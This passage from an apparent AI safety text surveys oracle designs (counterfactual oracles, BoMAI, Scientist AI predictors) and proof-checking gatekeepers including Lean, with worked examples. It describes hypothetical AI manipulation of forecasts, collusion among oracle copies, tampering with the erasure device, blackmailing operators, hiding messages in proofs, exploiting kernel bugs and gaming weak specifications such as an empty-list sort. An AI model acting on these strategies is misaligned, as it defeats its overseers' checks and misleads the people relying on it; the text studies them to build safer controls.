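Both forecasts are calibrated, so auditing the oracle's accuracy won't expose the problem. An oracle that causes runs will even have the better accuracy record. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example in which a trusted system predicts that a share will soon be worthless, the company goes bankrupt as a result, and the system earns full reward.

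A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose a forecast of 0.5 or more leads the government to guarantee deposits, which cuts the chance of a bank run to 0.05, while a lower forecast leaves it at 0.6. No forecast then matches the resulting chance of a run. The oracle minimises its expected squared error by forecasting exactly 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 whether or not a run happens. The actual chance of a run is then only 0.05. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop themselves from coming true.

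### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke, who also proposed the low-bandwidth oracle, designed the counterfactual oracle to remove the incentive to cause the run. It relies on a random erasure event, E, which might have a probability of 0.01:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
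3. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and gives the oracle its score.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The Brier loss with its sign reversed is one example.

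Assume that depositors who see no forecast behave as they would after a low one, so the chance of a run is 0.3.

| Forecast | Expected loss if people read it | Expected loss if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.69 |

Only the last column affects the counterfactual oracle's reward, so it answers 0.3. In the deposit guarantee example, it answers 0.6, and the government acts on the warning.

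Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an oracle which maximises R will report the expected value of F conditional on nobody reading its answer. They assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer or influence whether an erasure happens. With the Brier loss as a penalty, the oracle does better without an erasure, but if the operators add 1 to every score, it does better with one. In either case, it would have a reason to tamper with the random device.

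They also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An oracle scored on public forecasts would do best to announce 10.5, because the company would then make exactly 10.5. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its public forecasts remained too low, because it was predicting what each company would have made if nobody had seen the forecast.

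The experiment shows that training can produce the right answers in a simple case, but not that a highly capable system trained this way would care only about R, since a system with other aims could give the same answers during training.

### What erasure costs and rules out

With an erasure probability of 0.01, the operators get about one scored answer per 100 questions. Losing one forecast in 100 matters little, but learning from 1,000 scored answers would take about 100,000 questions. The operators could make erasures more frequent at first, since in theory the best answer is the same at any probability above zero. But if erasures become extremely rare, the expected reward for a good answer becomes tiny, and any other motive the oracle has could outweigh it.

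The oracle can answer only questions that the automatic system can score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, people test the treatment and the result reaches the scorer. The laboratory could ask about a compound that it already plans to test, because the test will go ahead whether or not anyone reads the answer. Asking for a new molecule would be harder, because after an erasure, automated equipment would have to make and test the molecule without anyone learning what it was. No one would then have the chance to stop the equipment from making something dangerous.

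The design is also unsuitable for predicting what will happen after people read the answer. An answer about the climate in 100 years couldn't be scored until then, which is too late to train the oracle.

After an erasure, the operators must not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects them to, it will predict a world in which people probably read the second oracle's answer. For example, if the central bank always asks a replacement, a forecast of 0.99 can become correct again, because each oracle expects its replacement to announce 0.99 and cause the run.

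### Several oracles at once

Oracles can affect one another's scores even if nobody repeats a question. Suppose 100 oracles each forecast the chance of a run at a different bank, and a separate random draw decides whether each forecast is erased. Panic spreads, so if the published forecasts for most banks are high, every bank faces a 0.99 chance of a run. If all the oracles forecast 0.99 and one forecast is erased, the other 99 still cause a panic, so the erased forecast is calibrated. No oracle could improve its expected score by changing only its own forecast.

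If the oracles all forecast 0.3, they would also have no reason to change their forecasts, but each would expect a loss of 0.21 in an erasure event, compared with 0.0099 in the panic. Oracles able to coordinate would therefore choose the panic. Copies of one model might do so without communicating, as might the AIs in Christiano's question-by-question scheme.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's method for asking several questions at once solves this version of the problem. It uses a single erasure event for the whole batch:

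R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + … + S(F_m, o_m)).

Either people read all 100 forecasts or they read none, so published forecasts can't affect the outcomes of hidden ones in the same batch.

Answers from earlier episodes are harder to deal with. A forecast that people read in March can change what happens in April, when a different oracle may be the one whose answer is erased. The March oracle's reward is already fixed at zero, so making April more predictable would neither raise nor lower it. But if every oracle followed a policy of helping its successors, each would benefit from its predecessors' help.

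An oracle that answers with a single number lowers its expected score if it gives anything other than its honest forecast. If it can also add several paragraphs of unscored explanation, it can use them to influence people without lowering its score. Operators should therefore ask only for numbers. The proof avoids the whole problem by assuming that each oracle cares only about its own reward, which developers would have to achieve in training.

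### Removing the incentive from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse the design with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how an agent's decisions, the state of the world and the agent's reward affect one another. For an ordinary forecaster whose answers affect events, arrows lead from the answer to the world and from the world to the reward, so the forecaster can gain by giving answers that change the world.

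The counterfactual oracle's diagram contains two copies of the world. The answer affects one copy, the actual world, while the reward depends on the other, in which nobody has read the answer. No path leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

The same analysis shows that some forecasters don't need erasures. If developers train a system on a fixed historical record, its answers can't affect outcomes that have already happened. Everitt and colleagues expect such a system to keep answering as if its forecasts had no effect, even after people start using those forecasts. The incentive to influence readers can return if developers keep training the system on outcomes that its forecasts have influenced.

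These diagrams describe an agent that understands its situation and maximises its reward. A real system's behaviour also depends on how developers train it, as the paper acknowledges.

Holtman proposes a version in which people can read every answer. The oracle learns a model of the real world, then uses it to model a hypothetical world where people see only a blank screen. It chooses the answer that would score best in the hypothetical world and displays it in the real one. Answers are erased only in the oracle's planning, so the central bank still receives every forecast.

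But the learning system must now predict how people would respond to a blank screen that they never see. Random erasures provide examples of such responses, and without them the system has none. Holtman suggests learning instead from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. If the bank asked about unemployment last month, for example, the records show how depositors behaved without a forecast about runs. This is a reasonable substitute unless people asked about unemployment because they didn't fear a run.

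### A myopic agent in a sealed room

The oracles above can't earn rewards for answers that people read. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design called BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence) that allows such rewards but requires the operator to give them before anything can happen outside the box.

The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the AI gets zero reward for the rest of the episode, and the episode ends before the door opens. The AI maximises only its reward for the current episode. That reward is fixed by the time the AI's answer can affect anything outside the room, so taking over the world would not increase it.

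BoMAI could propose a new molecule, because the operator can reward any answer that seems good. But the operator must judge it without leaving the room. To wait for results in animals, as the essay on myopic oracles recommended, the laboratory would have to keep the operator and all the test equipment inside.

The AI also has to learn that events outside can't affect its reward. The computer stores each reward in memory, so the AI might infer that its reward is either what the operator types or what the memory eventually contains. Both hypotheses fit everything the AI has seen, provided nobody has ever altered the memory. Under the second, the operator could affect the reward by later doing something that changed the stored number. Cohen and colleagues therefore warn that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

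Their solution is to favour models of the world that need little working memory during an episode. If a model needs ℓ memory cells, its initial weight is multiplied by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with 10²⁰ times less weight. A model that tracks how the outside world changes during an episode should need extra cells, while one that works out those changes after the episode ends can use unlimited memory to do so.

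Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- **Performance.** In the long run, the AI's expected reward per episode is at least that of a human mentor, who sometimes takes over for a whole episode. The mentor takes over less and less often as the AI has less to learn. The proof assumes that the AI's initial hypotheses include the true description of its environment and of the mentor's behaviour.
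- **Safety.** As β approaches zero, so does the probability that the AI will keep returning to dangerous models of its reward. With enough of a memory penalty, there will almost certainly be some episode after which it always uses a "benign" model, in which its actions can't raise the current reward by way of the outside world. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

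The safety theorem doesn't specify how many episodes this takes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) offer only an informal argument for the period before then, in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They expect the AI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That is plausible, particularly if the mentor demonstrates this early.

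The 2021 paper also looks for evidence that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. It compares the number of variables describing the environment in each of ten simulated control tasks with the width of the widest layer in the smallest neural network that succeeded at the task. Tasks with two to four variables needed widths of 8 to 24, while two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. But those two are easier and harder versions of the same task, so difficulty matters as well as size. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and they haven't made the relevant comparison, between a model of a room and a model of the same room plus the world outside.

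BoMAI would take far too much computation to run, because it has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds. A practical version would need a trained network that, like BoMAI, pursues reward only within the current episode and models that reward as something events outside the room can't change. Ordinary training has no setting like β that controls which models of the world a network learns.

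Even a perfect BoMAI would try to convince the operator that its answer was correct, whether or not it was. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the faults and try again. That argument is good when the answer is a mathematical proof, but weaker when it is a drug that convinces the operator and harms patients years later. An AI indifferent to the outside world would at least have no reason to aim for that harm.

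They take blackmail more seriously. The AI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator rewards it. They argue that the AI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. The laboratory would then have to discard the answer and anything else the operator learned from that session.

The 2021 paper also proposes a version that is scored on how well it helps the operator predict events. If the AI's explanation raises the operator's stated probability of an event from 0.5 to 0.8 and the event happens, the AI's score rises from about −0.69 to −0.22. The AI reasons as if its actions can't change the record of which events happened, so it doesn't try to falsify it. This rewards explanations that improve people's judgement, which is closer to what the laboratory wants than rewarding whatever the operator finds convincing.

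### Scientist AI

BoMAI still has a goal, though it is limited to one episode. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that explains the world without having goals of its own. This system is Scientist AI, mentioned earlier as a possible indifferent generator. It can make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect, so it would answer 0.3 in the bank example. They also expect it to become safer with more computing power, which should bring it closer to the single best solution of its training objective.

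The research organisation LawZero has since developed the argument further. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a Predictor that estimates the probability of statements from a fixed set of data. If D is the data and y is a statement about a situation x, the ideal answer is

P(y | x, D),

the probability that follows from the data and the system's initial assumptions. They make two main demands on training.

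The training data must distinguish what people say from what is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it may also learn to imitate the goals of the people who wrote it. If a company claimed that its compound is safe, the data would record this as "the company said that the compound is safe". "The compound is safe" would be a separate statement whose truth is unknown. The Predictor would have to estimate the probability that this second statement is true as part of explaining why the company made the claim, and the laboratory would ask for that probability.

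Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers must not reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what happened after people used its predictions. Even keeping the version whose forecasts were most accurate after release would break this rule, since in the bank example that could be the version that causes runs.

The Predictor can still estimate the effects of announcing each forecast. Separate, inspectable code then chooses which one to release. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.99 would both come true, and the code could choose 0.3 because it is safer. In the deposit example, where no forecast would come true, Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing one that comes close. That would mean announcing just under 50 per cent, which would leave the chance of a run at 60 per cent, although announcing 50 per cent would have reduced it to 5 per cent.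 The designers therefore have to decide which consequences matter instead of relying on a rule about accuracy.

A guardrail also checks each answer. It asks the Predictor how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. The main safety theorem concerns the risk that training produces a Predictor that would still be dangerous behind this guardrail:

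Pr(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most R × C, or one in a billion. If C were 10¹², the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing.

The inequality is easy to accept, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues think R is small because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If a plan had to get past 20 safety checks and each failed independently one time in 100, all 20 would fail with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. But errors in a trained network aren't independent, and one mistaken concept could affect all 20 checks. They expect C to be small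 because nothing in training directly rewards dangerous consequences, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only through accidental correlations. Both arguments are plausible, but developers would need to test them on the networks and training methods they intend to use.

The theorem also doesn't cover several ways people could be harmed. The data may not contain enough information to reveal a hazard, and users may deliberately misuse an honest answer. The guarantee applies to one Predictor, not to several that interact or to an agent built around one, and it doesn't rule out ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper sets out requirements for separating claims from facts but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. It also leaves it to experiments to show whether the Predictor will handle statements of fact correctly in fields where its data consist almost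 entirely of claims.

For the laboratory, the exclusion of agents matters most. A Predictor can estimate whether a molecule will be safe, but some other program has to propose the molecules. If that program searches widely for the molecules with the best predicted safety, even a completely honest Predictor may be a weak evaluation function. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls.

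### Honest advice that helps attackers

An oracle that gains nothing from influencing its readers can still give advice that helps the wrong person. The theorem of Mattsson and colleagues described earlier shows that an adviser whose advice is public can't fully help the defender and also provide any protection from the attacker.

A small example shows how advice on defence can reveal how to attack. A guard can protect one of two depots, and an attacker can strike one. An unprotected strike does 3 units of damage at the north depot and 1 at the south, while a strike on the protected depot does none. The AI advises guarding the north depot three quarters of the time, which limits the expected damage to 0.75 wherever the attacker strikes. The attacker can work out from this advice that he should strike the north depot a quarter of the time and the south depot otherwise, which guarantees him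 the same expected damage. This game is easy to solve without the advice, but in a very large one, knowing the defence could save the attacker most of the work.

The adviser can meet any two of the conditions by telling only the defender, telling everyone, or saying nothing. Saying nothing protects the defender only if the attacker can't solve every game unaided. Scoring only erased answers or training a Predictor without goals doesn't remove the conflict among the conditions, because correct advice helps the attacker.

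Partial help can sometimes avoid the problem. The earlier example, where revealing only some facts raised the defender's payoff, has four equally likely situations. In two, the defender has a winning move if she knows the situation, and in the other two the attacker does. The AI announces the situation only when this helps the defender. She then wins in the first two situations and breaks even on average in the other two.

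Selective silence can also backfire when the players' interests are not strictly opposed. In another example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI knows which. Without the AI, the attacker chooses a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2. Suppose the AI publishes verifiable facts whenever they help the defender. When she is strong, the AI reveals it, the attacker stays away, and her payoff is 3. When she is weak, the AI's silence reveals that too, the attacker launches a major attack, and her payoff is −10. Her average payoff falls to −3.5, so she would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. A gatekeeper that blocks some answers could cause the same problem if outsiders can see which questions went unanswered.

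Mattsson and colleagues suggest making the advice private, either by screening users or by encrypting answers so that only the defender can read them. They note that companies already limit early access to some leading models to approved users. An AI could also ask follow-up questions that a real defender would find easier to answer than an attacker would, but an attacker may keep pretending to be a defender if the advice is valuable enough. Screening should work better when users can prove something that an attacker can't easily fake, such as control of the computer system they want to protect.

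## Gatekeepers that check proofs

Even an honest Predictor can only estimate how likely an answer is to be right. In mathematics, though, a gatekeeper can require a proof from the AI with every theorem, use a small program to check each step, and block any theorem whose proof fails. The check doesn't depend on whether the AI is trustworthy or its argument is persuasive.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If a proof has 50 steps and ten moves are possible at each, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences to search blindly, but only 50 steps to check. Mathematicians don't search blindly, but the difference is still large, and *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* gives the ease of checking as one reason for confidence in formal proofs. In a recent example, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*,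 an unreleased OpenAI model took about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It took 17 more hours to verify the solution, including the time spent translating it into a form that a computer can check.

If false theorems are the only danger and the checker never accepts one, the AI gains nothing by searching longer, unlike in the earlier billion-to-one search.

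### From statement to verdict

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem detach (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. Its assumptions are the propositions P and Q, a proof h that P implies Q, and a proof p of P, and its conclusion is Q. The proof, `h p`, applies h to p.

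Lean treats h as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check the theorem, it confirms that p is a proof of P, the input h requires, and that applying h to p gives a proof of Q, the proposition to be proved. If the author had written only `p`, Lean would have rejected the theorem, because p proves P, not Q. Neither check depends on the author's reputation or motives.

The part of Lean that makes these comparisons is called the kernel. Most proofs are too long to write out this way, so authors use tactics, which are programs that construct the steps. For example, a tactic called `decide` can prove that 2 + 2 ≠ 5. A faulty tactic may produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it, so users need to trust only the kernel, not the thousands of tactics people have written.

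### What the checker depends on

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest authors, who make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to trick the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean then treats that step as an assumption. The manual describes four increasingly strict checks.

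| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted this proof | A missing step in an earlier result that the proof uses |
| List of assumptions | Shows missing steps and added assumptions in every result used | Code that adds a theorem without the usual check |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Malicious code that runs while Lean prepares the files |
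| Comparator | Prepares the files in a sandbox and compares the theorem with the operators' own copy | Errors in the kernel, the sandbox, Comparator or the operators' copy |

The malicious code in the third row is a particular problem when the proof comes from a boxed AI. A Lean file can contain programs that Lean runs before the kernel has checked the proof, and they can do anything the user's own programs can. A laboratory that checked its AI's proofs on an ordinary networked computer would therefore be running the AI's code outside the box. With Comparator, the operators write the theorem themselves, and the AI's code runs only in the sandbox. The tool then exports the proof as data and checks it outside the sandbox.

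The kernel itself has had errors. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, malicious code could use the error to prove any theorem, but only if the code ran in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was unaffected.

A more serious one followed within days. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads eventually to 1. The disproof had no missing steps, but it exploited a kernel bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28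 July, and the developers published a fix an hour after his report.

Any statement follows from a contradiction, so until that day a malicious author could have gotten any theorem accepted. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, in the Lean Language Reference, adds that the bug worked even against Comparator, Lean's strictest check. Lean had therefore been a weak evaluation function even with that check. But the damage is easier to repair than a chemist's mistaken approval, because a laboratory can recheck all its old proofs with the corrected kernel.

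*Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that ordinary testing is bad at catching such errors because they are rare and tend to occur in cases the developers never thought to test. It therefore recommends independent checkers and presents one written in Lean itself. The Lean Kernel Arena now tests rival checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid ones they accept.

According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool can also run a second checker, nanoda, alongside the official kernel. Nanoda did not have the July bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, which nanoda's developers had only just fixed. A second checker doesn't restore the guarantee, but it makes the AI's task harder, because the AI has to find an invalid proof that both checkers accept.

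### An empty list in perfect order

Even a flawless checker establishes only that the formal statement is true. Suppose the laboratory asks its AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do, requires only that the output be in ascending order. The AI could submit this:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
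    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and the proof is valid. The laboratory forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Fixing this takes some care. The table shows what a program could return for the list [3, 1, 3] under different specifications.

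| Requirement | Output that passes |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | [] |
| Ascending order and the same length | [0, 0, 0] |
| Ascending order and the same numbers, ignoring repeats | [1, 3] |
| Ascending order and each number as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] |

Only the last specification determines the output completely. It still doesn't cover speed, so a program could meet it by trying every ordering until it found the right one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years.

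An AI that searches for the easiest way to pass will probably find the empty list. But people can find a gap in a specification more easily than a blind spot in a learned scorer. They can read the specification before the AI writes anything, try to satisfy it with deliberately bad programs, and tighten it each time they succeed.

They must read the statement itself, because a theorem's name has no effect on Lean's check. Lean would accept a theorem called `compound_is_safe` whose statement is 1 + 1 = 2.

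A valid proof may also be harmful to read. Lean ignores comments, so an AI could put a page of persuasive text between two correct steps. Even without comments, it could encode a message by choosing which valid proof to give. As with Christiano's filter, the laboratory could choose to read only the verdict, but it would then lose any new ideas in the proof, and those may be worth more than the theorem.

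### Weaker tools inside a proof

People often ask mathematical software for an answer instead of a proof. Computer algebra systems simplify formulas, solve equations and find integrals, and *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* treats their errors as a small-scale version of the oracle problem. For example, a system may give the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is right for every n except −1, where the formula divides by zero and the correct answer is a logarithm. Simplifying an equation before solving it can also cause errors. If a system reduces (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 to x − 1 = 0, it will return x = 1, although the original expression is undefined there.

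These flaws are harmless to a physicist who recognises them, but the paper warns that a larger AI with such a system as a component could exploit them to manipulate a user. Making the component reliable would leave the larger AI with fewer loopholes but would not make that AI trustworthy.

The paper describes a proof that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 5. The proof assistant Isabelle handles the overall argument, an induction on n, and the algebra system Maple expands (n + 1)⁵. In the set-up described, neither could finish the proof alone. But if Isabelle accepts the expansion without checking it, the proof is only as reliable as Maple.

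A safer design is to build the algebra system inside a proof assistant, which then proves that each simplification is correct. This takes a lot of work, because existing algebra systems represent hundreds of person-years of programming. For many problems, it takes less work to let the untrusted tool find the answer and then check only that answer. For instance, anyone trying to prove the formula for the integral of xⁿ would have to rule out n = −1 to complete the proof.

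### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of AI-generated mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42 per cent of the main results have a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

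The first corrections came within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the errors, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

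These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the final error rate because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results that have no Lean proof.

He has good reason to worry because there are so many attempts. Suppose a model solves 340 of 4,000 problems, and an informal review accepts 1 per cent of the 3,660 failures. About 37 of the 377 accepted results, nearly one in ten, would be wrong. If every result needed a Lean proof of a correctly written statement, failed attempts could get through only by exploiting a bug in the checker.

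OpenAI had met this stricter standard in August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with Lean proofs of the results, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. The document runs to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts the checker can confirm the results by studying only their formal statements and the definitions behind them, which is far less work than following every argument.

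A valid Lean proof does not show that the written proof published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version of it. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the Lean version had passed might have concluded that the written proof was right.

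They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. One written lemma bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two separate proofs.

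The mismatch between the formal proof and the written paper hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a laboratory that builds on a lemma from the paper, because nobody has checked that lemma. An AI with aims of its own could deliberately attach a valid formal proof to a misleading explanation. The laboratory should rely only on statements that the checker has verified.

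Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no computer can do in every case. Their result is about translating every possible text, including extremely ambiguous ones, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one short theorem with its formal version, which is all a gatekeeper needs.

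When nobody can rely on a formal check, people have to judge the proof themselves. In October OpenAI claimed that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced of the proof before releasing it, so it acted as a human gatekeeper.

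### Proofs about the world

A proof checker can't judge a new drug from its formula alone, because the drug's effects depend on facts that the formula doesn't contain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof checking to such cases with three components. A world model describes mathematically the effects of an AI's output. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the model, the output meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it does.

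If M is the world model, x the output and φ the specification, one possible guarantee is

Pr_M(the effects of x satisfy φ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the accepted risk. The proposal makes no assumptions about how developers built the AI or whether they understand it, so it suits a laboratory with a system that it doesn't trust.

Suppose the AI proposes a dose for a drug that drips steadily into a patient's blood. In a simple world model, the concentration rises towards the dose rate divided by the clearance, which is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. The model assumes a clearance of between 5 and 20 litres per hour, and the specification caps the concentration at 2 milligrams per litre. If the AI proposes 8 milligrams per hour, the verifier can prove that the concentration will stay below 8/5, or 1.6, milligrams per litre and accept the dose. It would reject 12 milligrams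 per hour, which could produce a concentration of 2.4.

The proof is valid, but the dose may still hurt someone. A patient with a damaged liver might clear only 2 litres per hour, so the concentration would rise to 4 milligrams per litre and the model would be wrong. If the drug harms the kidneys at 1 milligram per litre, the specification is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety they could provide. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models fully audited by experts or formally derived from the laws of physics. The scale for specifications runs from the intuitions of human judges, through written rules that an AI interprets, to a formal account of everything people might want. The chemist and the language-model judge described earlier are near the bottom of this second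 scale. Engineers already write formal specifications for aircraft controllers and medical devices, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise, partly because people disagree about what counts as harm.

They also require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely, rather than a score it could always raise. This removes the pressure to keep optimising once an output is acceptable. But an AI with its own aims could still choose an acceptable output that exploits an error in the model.

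Dalrymple was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, when the paper came out. In ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, a "gatekeeper" is a system that checks another AI's outputs in this way before they take effect.

### Whether any world model is accurate enough

The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. A model good enough for a drip may exist, but the most important hazards involve economies, ecosystems and human decisions, where small prediction errors can grow quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies.

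They point out that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000.

This calculation accounts for long plans, but it is harder to apply to an untrusted AI. A model might fail in one situation in a thousand on average, but an AI that understood the model could plan its way into those situations. The bound is then valid only if ε holds for the steps the AI chooses, which can't be established with ordinary accuracy tests.

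A more cautious method is to prove safety for every possibility within a set, without saying how likely each one is. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, because it may be impossible to build a model of it that is both accurate and easy to interpret. The range of clearances in the drug example is such a set. Extending it down to 2 litres per hour would protect the patient with the damaged liver, but it would cut the highest permitted dose from 10 milligrams per hour to 4, which might be too little to work for patients who clear the drug quickly. Widening the set would also restrict the permitted plans in a much more complicated model, and if the set were wide enough, no useful plan would pass.

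Their second reply is that an AI must be able to plan reliably to take over the world, so if such AIs are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But the AI needs to predict only the consequences of one plan that works, whereas the verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it accepts. An accurate model hidden inside the AI is also of little use to people who can't inspect it or trust the AI to report it truthfully.

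Their best reply is that the objection applies to every safety method, since all of them depend on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. In the dosing example, a doctor can see the assumed range of clearances and object to it before anyone receives the drug, which she couldn't do if the same assumption were implicit in a learned scorer. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, and people may trust a dose too much because a computer has proved it safe.

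The missing knowledge about the laboratory's new molecule is biological. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data. A verifier can prove that a dose stays below a limit, but researchers still have to find the right limit through experiments and patient trials.

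## Judging answers with the help of a second AI

Much of what a laboratory knows about a drug is in trial reports and test records. A proof checker can't evaluate them, and a chemist may not have time to read them all. A second AI could read them, look for mistakes in the first AI's answer, and show her only the passage that matters.

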